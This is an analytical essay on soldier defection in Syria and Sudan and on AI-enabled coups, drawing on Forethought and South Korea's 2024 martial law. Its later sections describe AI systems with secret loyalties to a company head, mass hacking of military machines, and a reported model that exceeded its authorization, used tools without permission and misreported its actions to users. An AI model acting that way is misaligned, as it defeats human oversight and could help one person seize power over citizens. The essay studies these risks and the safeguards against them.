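The most dramatic claims come from Middle East Eye's *How Syrian mutinies and betrayal sunk Iran's support for Assad*, which relies largely on unnamed commanders from militias allied to Assad. They say that Syrian soldiers near Homs shot at Hezbollah fighters from behind and killed eight, and that an Iranian general then ordered his forces to leave Syria. The commanders had lost, so they had reason to blame treachery. They also say that a Syrian officer murdered Iran's top adviser in Aleppo, but the officer who spoke to New Lines Magazine says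 that rebels killed the adviser. AFP's *‘It’s all over’* (2025) reports that Iran's consulate in Damascus was already empty by the evening of 5 December, so Iran may have been preparing to leave regardless of what happened at Homs.

The collapse began as desertion at the front and spread upwards, until commanders disappeared and left the remaining soldiers without orders. Soldiers did not defect on a large scale, but this did little to help Assad, because the rebels only needed them to go home.

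### Was Alawite loyalty unconditional?

Assad's core was largely Alawite, and Alsaadi's theory predicts that members of such a minority will stay loyal because they fear the majority. Some of the regime's traditional supporters clearly fought and died in the first week of the 2024 collapse, so Balanche's claim that the army's Alawite pillar "simply did not fight" is too sweeping. At least 65 percent of the documented dead at Aleppo came from Homs, Hama, Tartus and Latakia, the provinces where the Guard and the 25th Division recruited most heavily. Those provinces have Sunni residents too, so this isn't a count of Alawites.

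Balanche also says that the war had killed a third of Alawite men between twenty and fifty. If Alawites were a tenth of about 22 million Syrians, and men of that age were a fifth of Alawites, this would mean almost 150,000 dead. Sayigh writes only of tens of thousands, but even that is an enormous loss for a small community. He argues that Assad broke an implicit pact with the Alawites by letting their living standards collapse after they had died for him. According to New Lines Magazine, more than 30,000 young Alawite men on the coast were evading conscription by the end. *The reasons behind the different outcomes of power struggle in Syria* (Niakooee and Mousavi Kordmiri, 2025) also lists falling support among minorities as one cause of the collapse.

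In the earlier formula, inflation and corruption reduce *a*. To take invented numbers, if an Alawite officer's *a* falls from 9 to 3 while his *b* stays at 1, his cut-off rises from 10 to 25 percent. If the departure of Iran and Hezbollah then lowers the regime's chances to 20 percent, he leaves, although he would have stayed in the same crisis ten years earlier. This may help explain why Assad's last-minute offer of a 50 percent pay rise did so little. For a soldier earning $30 a month, the rise was worth $15, and only if he thought the regime would survive to pay it.

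In Enab Baladi's *11 days end 53 years*, Al-Mustafa says the regime's appeals for volunteers were an attempt to mobilise Alawites by frightening them. Witnesses told the Telegraph that commanders had described HTS as Islamic State under another name, which made soldiers run sooner.

The fear was reasonable, since massacres of Alawites followed on the coast in 2025. But Alawites could fear the rebels and still conclude that Assad no longer protected them. Alsaadi's theory is better at explaining which side people choose than whether they keep fighting. Even in December 2024, few Alawite officers joined the rebels, as a theory of linked fate would predict. But many stopped serving the regime, which left Assad no better off than if they had switched sides.

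After Assad's fall, Reuters found that two exiled members of his circle and other factions were financing more than 50,000 fighters, mostly to win their loyalty. Maher al-Assad had not given money or orders to the thousands of former soldiers he still controlled.

### Bashir's several armies

Sayigh contrasts the Syrian and Sudanese armies. Syria's army was so entangled with Assad's personal networks that its generals had no habit of acting politically on their own, so they could decline to fight for him but not replace him. Sudan's army was able to remove Bashir in 2019 and keep power.

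Bashir had spent decades trying to keep his forces from turning against him. *Unpacking Ethnic Stacking* (Allen 2019) examines three of those forces and argues that ethnic stacking is several different tactics, whose effects depend on which ranks a ruler stacks and with whom.

In the regular army, Bashir drew senior officers almost exclusively from the riverain Arabs, whose three leading tribes on the Nile north of Khartoum made up about 5 percent of the population, and he favoured Islamists. He recruited ordinary soldiers much more widely. He also purged the army, executing 28 officers after an alleged coup plot in 1990 and forcing up to a third of the officer corps into retirement within five years. Allen credits this stacking of the senior ranks with making the army loyal, but the purges could have had much the same effect.

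The government founded the Popular Defence Forces in 1989 and made military training in them compulsory for young men. By 1996 they had 150,000 members, compared with the army's 80,000. They fought poorly and many Sudanese dodged the training, but Bashir could use them as a counterweight to the army. When the army's commanders grew uneasy, he let them take control of appointments in the Popular Defence Forces. In 1999 he used the army to defeat Hassan al-Turabi, the Islamist leader who had helped bring him to power.

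The third force was a collection of tribal militias, whose commanders and fighters were mostly Arab. Bashir used them to fight wars in which civilians suffered terribly. In April 2003 rebels in Darfur, in the west, raided an airbase at El Fasher, destroyed seven aircraft and killed more than seventy troops. Many of the army's ordinary soldiers came from Darfur, and the government feared that they would defect if it sent them to fight there, so it armed Arab militias from the region instead. Like Bahrain's rulers, Bashir gave the work to others rather than test soldiers whose loyalty he doubted.

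Allen argues that the militias prolonged Bashir's rule by keeping the outlying regions divided and at war. They did stop rebels from seriously threatening Khartoum. It is harder to say whether Bashir would have fallen sooner without them, because the wars also exhausted the army and ended with the loss of South Sudan.

### The protector who changed his mind

In 2013 Sudan's government organised many Darfur militiamen into the Rapid Support Forces (RSF), under Mohamed Hamdan Dagalo, known as Hemedti. The RSF was first placed under the intelligence service. A 2017 law made it part of the armed forces, but it kept its own command and answered to Bashir. It protected him from both the army and the intelligence service, either of which might have tried to remove him.

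Hemedti was a poor fit for that role. He came from a family of Arab herders in Darfur, not from the riverain elite, so he shared with Bashir the broad identity that Allen finds in the militias but not the narrow one that bound the senior generals. He also had his own money from gold mining and foreign patrons from supplying fighters to the Saudi-led war in Yemen. Like Ali Mohsen in Yemen, he could keep his soldiers without the president. In the formula his *b* was large, because whoever followed Bashir would have to bargain with him.

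Protests over prices began in December 2018 and soon turned against Bashir. On 6 April 2019 a huge crowd reached the army's headquarters in Khartoum and stayed there. Hemedti declined to use his men to clear the crowd. On 11 April the generals deposed Bashir, and within days Hemedti was deputy head of the military council that replaced him.

Bashir's removal was a coup by Powell and Thyne's definition. It was not a defection to the protesters, though it looked like one for a few days. Sayigh thinks the generals removed him to protect their own position and preserve the core of the regime. On 3 June security forces, with the RSF prominent among them, attacked the protest camp, and doctors allied with the opposition counted more than a hundred dead.

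Commanders who fear one another's forces have a reason to agree before any of them acts, and the crowd outside the headquarters gave Sudan's generals a shared reason to remove Bashir. Once he had gone, nobody had authority over both the army and the RSF. Hemedti and the army's commander, Abdel Fattah al-Burhan, seized power from civilians together in October 2021. They then quarrelled over how quickly the RSF would merge into the army, and on 15 April 2023 their forces went to war. The army retook Khartoum in March 2025, and the RSF captured El Fasher that October.

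### Delaying defection and ending it

| Question | Syria, November–December 2024 | Sudan, April 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Did the core itself stay loyal? | Parts fought at Aleppo and Hama; the units around Damascus dissolved | No; the RSF's commander joined the generals who deposed Bashir |
| Did fewer individuals leave other units? | No; desertion was general | Unclear; the main forces stayed intact |
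| Did whole units stop changing sides? | Mostly, but many surrendered or went home | No; their commanders turned on Bashir together |
| Did the regime survive? | No | Bashir fell, but his generals kept power |

The answers to the same questions were more favorable for Syria in 2013. But a loyal core can only delay defection unless the ruler also removes the soldiers' reasons for leaving. One way to tell whether he has done so is to see whether soldiers still try to leave when the fighting stops. From 2020 Syria's front lines were quiet and the regime had retaken every major city, but soldiers kept paying to go home.

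The delay still helped Assad a great deal, because it kept him in power until Russia and Iran could rescue him, and then for years longer. But he discharged soldiers during the quiet years while his officers sold leave and fuel, so he entered the next crisis with a weaker core than he had in 2011.

In Sudan, by contrast, the RSF grew stronger over time, and its commander became less dependent on Bashir. A ruler's guard may become unable to fight for him if he neglects it, or stop needing him if he lets it acquire its own money and allies.

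## What the record implies for automated loyal units

Assad's guards went home when they thought he had lost, and Hemedti joined the generals who removed Bashir. A ruler guarded by machines might avoid both dangers. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that advanced AI could let a single person seize a country without winning over any soldiers.

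### The argument for a machine core

Even a dictator depends on soldiers, officials and workers, who can withhold their cooperation. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar imagine AI systems that outperform the best human experts and can control robots able to replace soldiers. If those systems obeyed one person, that person would no longer need anyone else's cooperation.

Military AI could be made loyal to a head of state openly, since one who commands the armed forces has a respectable reason to ask that it obey him. In one hypothetical scenario, an army under pressure from a foreign rival buys robots trained to obey both the law and the head of state, but nobody specifies which takes priority. The robots therefore carry out some of his illegal orders.

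The loyalty could also be secret. The head of an AI company might order systems that appear to serve the state but obey him, and those systems could pass the hidden loyalty on to the ones they help design. A small group with far better hacking tools than anyone else could also take over machines that had been loyal to others.

None of this requires automating the whole army. In the AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson draws on Naunihal Singh's *Seizing Power*, which argues that soldiers in a coup mainly want to end up on the winning side. He says a coup can succeed if 10 percent of the forces act for the plotters and the other 90 percent do nothing. The wish to be on the winning side, which drives defection cascades, can therefore help the plotters.

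Forethought is mostly concerned with coups, including those in which an elected leader removes the limits on his own power. The rulers in this history also used their loyal units against uprisings. In both cases, a leader's plans can fail because the people who would have to use force refuse.

### South Korea, December 2024

Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* gives a recent example from South Korea, where military commanders refused orders during a constitutional crisis. It says their refusal probably prevented a greater catastrophe.

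President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law at 22:27 on 3 December 2024 and sent troops to the National Assembly, which could lift it. The Korea Times (2025) reported that Lieutenant General Kwak Jong-geun, who led the Army Special Warfare Command, later testified that Yoon had told him by phone to drag out the people inside. Yoon's former defence minister denied the accusation. At about 01:00, 190 lawmakers, including 18 from Yoon's party, voted unanimously to lift martial law, according to Amnesty International's *A 6-hour lesson from Korea* (2025).

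*The Professional Duty to Resist Unlawful Orders* (Won 2025) names several people who refused or stalled that night. The last column of the table addresses whether their resistance would have disappeared if machines had replaced the troops at the Assembly and nothing else had changed.

| Person | What he or she did | Would machine troops have removed this check? |
|---|---|---|
| Col. Kim Moon-sang, who controlled Seoul's airspace | Refused three times to let the troops' helicopters through | No |
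| Col. Yoon Bi-na and six other military lawyers | Objected to seizing the election commission's servers | No |
| Lt. Col. Ryu Ga-young, legal director of the 1st Corps | Advised that an order to the corps was illegal; it sent no troops | No |
| Hong Jang-won, deputy head of the intelligence service | Did not help to arrest people on Yoon's list | No |
| Col. Cho Sung-hyun, Capital Defense Command | Told his troops to wait across the river | Yes, unless orders still went through him |
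| Lt. Col. Kim Hyung-ki, ordered to remove lawmakers | Responded passively | Yes, unless orders still went through him |

Kim Moon-sang's refusals delayed the helicopters by 40 minutes. They landed at 23:40, which left 82 minutes before the vote at 01:02. Without the delay, the troops would have had about two hours.

So much of the resistance came from unarmed people far from the Assembly. To remove it, Yoon would have needed machines in air traffic control and the legal offices too. Forethought expects governments to automate such work, so the Korean case supports its broad argument about automated government better than a narrow one about armed robots.

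One of the refusals is also now disputed. In August 2026 a special prosecutor indicted Cho for his part in the insurrection. According to Asia Business Daily's *Do Not Cross Seogang Bridge*, the prosecutor's team says he told units to take batons and move towards the Assembly, and did not immediately order a withdrawal after learning that he was to remove lawmakers. Cho's lawyers say he deliberately kept the troops at the bridge. An earlier special prosecutor had not charged him, judging his response passive or a refusal. Herald Business reports evidence that he told the waiting men to leave their firearms in the vehicles, which could mean he was preparing to use force or trying to limit it.

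ICONnect's *Testing Democratic Resilience* says that soldiers and police carried out the orders half-heartedly that night and that some actively resisted. Nobody changed sides, so these refusals were not defections. Dahl and colleagues found that this kind of shirking is more common when the opposition is unarmed. Preventing it is the most obvious benefit a ruler would gain from machines that follow orders.

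Amnesty International attributes the refusals to forty years in which South Koreans had held officials accountable. The trials since then have shown that the officers had reason to be cautious. A court sentenced Yoon to life imprisonment in February 2026, according to The Korea Herald's *Yoon Suk Yeol sentenced to life for leading insurrection*. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Two years after martial law, 75 have been indicted* reports that five senior military commanders received between nine and 18 years that September. The risk of prison gives an officer who expects the president to fail a strong reason to stall, but it would not deter a machine.

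### Human and automated cores compared

A soldier who thinks the regime is about to fall has less to gain by staying. A machine built only to obey has nothing to gain by staying or leaving, so its behaviour doesn't change when the regime becomes less likely to survive. Machines with the Republican Guard's orders could have kept guarding Damascus as the rebels approached. They might also have kept fighting after Assad left, when human soldiers spared the city a battle by going home.

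The ruler would still have to worry about loyalty, mainly among the people who instruct and control the machines. He might need so few of them that he could choose them all from his own family. But they would have their own reasons to stay or leave, and one of them could do far more damage by leaving than an ordinary soldier.

Machines would also ease the shortage of trustworthy men. Even if every Alawite man of military age had served, they would have been too few to police Syria by Quinlivan's yardstick, and Bahrain had to recruit abroad. The size of a machine core would depend on money and factories, not on the size of a community, which a ruler cannot easily increase. Forethought cites a rough estimate that humanoid robots cost $18 an hour to operate and could fall below $1 once they are mass-produced. The estimate is for general labour, so it is a poor guide to what an armed robot would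 cost, though that cost could fall too.

In the threshold model, replacing even some of the regular units with machines could stop a cascade early. Suppose the ruler in the original example, where all 80 regular units defect, replaces ten of them at random with machines that never defect. If the lowest threshold he removes is 6, the units with thresholds 0 to 5 defect, but the next human unit needs to see seven defections and sees only six. On average, the cascade would stop after about six units. Ten new units of loyal men would have the same effect, but a ruler who has already armed everyone he trusts can't find them. Real cascades are probably less sensitive to gaps in the thresholds.

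The same shortage limited supervision in Syria, where officers sold leave to men who wanted to escape. AI could process far more information about what soldiers say and where they go than the four intelligence agencies could, so it might catch soldiers who escape alone, whom Syria's system mostly missed, as well as those who plot together. Soldiers also couldn't bribe the AI, though they might still bribe the officer who reads its reports.

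Distance, which protected defectors in eastern Libya, might also matter less. If machines were cheap enough to station everywhere, a unit that changed sides in a distant town would no longer have weeks to prepare, and it couldn't persuade the machines to join it. Foreign aircraft could still destroy the machines on the road. The threat would also deter regular officers only if they believed that the machines worked.

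Automated units might cause more resentment in the army than loyal human units do, at least at first. Governments that start to recruit foreigners seem to face more mutinies, and African officers have resisted the building of ethnic armies. A plan to replace soldiers with machines would threaten most of the army at once, while its soldiers still had their weapons. If the ruler got through that period, fewer soldiers would be left to resent the change.

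Over a long war, inflation would not demoralise a core force of machines as it did Assad's core troops, but corruption could still weaken it. Officers who sold leave and fuel could also sell batteries and spare parts, possibly without anyone noticing until the ruler ordered the machines into action.

### What rulers would still need from people

Until machines can also build and repair one another, automated units will need technicians, parts suppliers, and programmers. These people don't have to shoot anyone, so they may object less than soldiers do, but they could slow their work without openly refusing, much as the Korean troops did. A technicians' strike would probably take days or weeks to disable a force, which might be too slow to stop a coup but fast enough to matter in a long uprising.

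A ruler who imported his machines would depend on whoever made them, much as Assad came to depend on Iran and Hezbollah. A foreign manufacturer could weaken his force just by stopping updates. A domestic manufacturer might be more dangerous, because its head could end up like Hemedti, with his own force and no further need for the president. In another of Forethought's scenarios, the head of a national AI project secretly makes the army's systems loyal to him, then uses combat robots to surround the White House.

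Identical machines can also fail together. Suppose a ruler has 100 units, each with a 5 percent chance of being out of action on the decisive day. In both rows of this table he loses five units on average:

| Cause of failure | Chance of losing 20 or more units | Chance of losing all 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Separate faults in each unit | about 1 in 10 million | practically zero |
| One fault that all units share | 5% | 5% |

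The numbers are invented, but Forethought considers shared weaknesses plausible, because AI from a single developer might design most military systems and reuse the same software in them. It worries that someone could hack many machines at once, disable some and use the rest to take power. That threatens the ruler as much as his opponents. Soldiers with different origins and grievances rarely all leave in the same hour, and even Assad's army took twelve days to collapse.

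### Can a ruler count on obedience?

This comparison has so far assumed that the machines do what their owner wants. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it had scrapped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said in Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model release over safety concerns* that the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorization".

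Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns* describes two faults in GPT-6.1 Astra. The model would push ahead with a task without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools and services even where this might be unsafe. It was also more deceptive than its predecessor and did not always tell users truthfully what it had done. Jain described a trade-off, since a model that stays strictly within its scope may give up too easily when a task becomes difficult.

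OpenAI had designed the model for ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex, so the tests are only indirect evidence about weapons. The model also did more than its users had allowed, but it wasn't disloyal in the sense of taking someone else's side. A ruler might tolerate some overreach in a force meant to frighten people. But shooting protesters seems to have swelled the crowds in eastern Libya, and a machine that used force without orders could have the same effect. If it then misreported what it had done, the ruler would not know why the crowd had grown.

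OpenAI caught these faults before release and could wait. According to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*, the company will keep the same base model for later versions of GPT-6, look for the cause, and use further training to reward correct behaviour. It may succeed, so one model's failure doesn't show that machines will always be unreliable. A ruler with crowds outside his palace would have less time to test, and Forethought expects crises to lead to rushed deployments.

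### What exists in 2026

Forethought's 2025 argument is a forecast. Forethought says all the main risks it identifies depend on AI much more advanced than the systems of 2025, and cites researchers and industry leaders who thought AI might surpass human experts within five or ten years. It describes the military AI of 2025 as built to follow instructions, with human operators responsible for keeping within the law. Those systems were not autonomous or widespread enough for a hacker to stage a coup with them.

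More recently, Anthropic's AI model Claude was reportedly involved in the American raid on Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, and helped with targeting in the conflict with Iran, according to Forethought's policy article. In both cases, Claude reportedly assisted human forces, who could in principle still have refused.

That leaves open how much the most capable armed drones and ground robots can do without an operator. To put down an uprising, a ruler's forces have to run checkpoints, search houses, arrest particular people and hold a district for months, all of which is harder than finding and hitting a target. A drone that could choose its own targets would still do little of this. It could help him punish a defecting unit long before it could replace the regular forces, so some of the mechanisms compared above could become practical years before others.

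### Safeguards and the objections to them

Forethought proposes that military AI should follow the law and refuse orders to break it. But it can be hard to tell whether an order is legal. In South Korea, presidents may declare martial law in some circumstances, and the court that convicted Yoon said that a declaration alone does not automatically amount to insurrection. The court reached its verdict 14 months after the event, whereas an automated unit at the Assembly gate would have had minutes to decide whether its orders were lawful.

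Ryu, the legal director, reached the right answer that night and her corps stayed where it was, but other corps sent troops. If every corps had relied on copies of the same AI, they would probably all have made the same choice. Law-following systems could therefore block an unlawful order in every unit or in none.

Someone also has to decide what the law means when officials disagree. Forethought considers having AI predict how a committee or court would rule, but points out that machines that always deferred to a court would let the court stage a coup. If the machines interpreted the law themselves, they could act on loopholes nobody had foreseen. Forethought recommends testing an enormous range of unusual cases in advance, which would help but can't cover every crisis. The GPT-6.1 Astra results raise a more basic difficulty, since developers who struggle to keep a model within its user's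 instructions may also struggle to keep it within the law.

A simpler rule, which Forethought proposes more tentatively, would forbid autonomous weapons from firing on a country's own citizens and leave any domestic insurrection to human soldiers. This would keep people in the role where most of the refusals in this history occurred, and it requires less legal judgement from a machine. But the machine would still have to tell citizens from foreign invaders, and a ruler could describe protesters as foreign agents.

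Other proposals would divide control among more people. Several senior officials might have to approve an order to a large group of machines, and perhaps a court could veto it. Or junior officers could each command a small group, so that a general could use many machines only through human subordinates. The Korean evidence favours the second arrangement. The courts have convicted five senior commanders for their part in the operation, so a rule requiring several generals to agree might not have stopped Yoon. Most of the military resistance that Won describes came from colonels and lieutenant colonels.

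Sudan suggests another problem with divided control. The army and the RSF removed Bashir together and then fought a war against each other. Separate commanders can check a ruler, but they can also take power from him or fight each other for it, and automating their forces would not resolve that conflict.

Refusal may not be enough. If most machines do nothing in a constitutional crisis, a small group loyal to one man meets no resistance, as in Davidson's example. De Bruin found that separate forces help defeat coups mainly by giving some soldiers a reason to resist. A system that only refuses would withhold its help from a coup but do nothing to stop it.

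Forethought also wants armies to buy from several independent developers, so that a hidden loyalty in one company's systems could not decide the outcome. Outside auditors would look for such loyalties, and each weapon would have a remote off-switch that worked without the AI's cooperation. The switch would guard against some shared faults, but whoever controlled it could disarm the state, so a ruler would want to choose that person himself.

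Few of these ideas are law in the United States. Forethought says that only a Defense Department directive governs autonomous weapons there, and that the government could rescind it at any time. It suggests adding limits to the annual defence bill, which Congress has to pass. It accepts that rules may slow adoption and that a democracy also has to survive foreign competition. It also says that a determined leader could remove many safeguards on his way to power, but thinks that other leaders would try to seize power only if an easy opportunity arose.

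Its proposals are meant for democracies, but the rulers in this history had much more control over their own laws than democratic leaders do. Bahrain's king acted under emergency rule in March 2011, so a machine trained to follow Bahraini law would probably have helped to clear protesters from the Pearl Roundabout. Suppliers might have more influence over such a ruler than his own courts, because he can't change a company's terms of service on his own. An exporter could forbid using its systems against civilians, but this would work only if it could tell how the ruler was using them and no other supplier would sell him the same thing without conditions.
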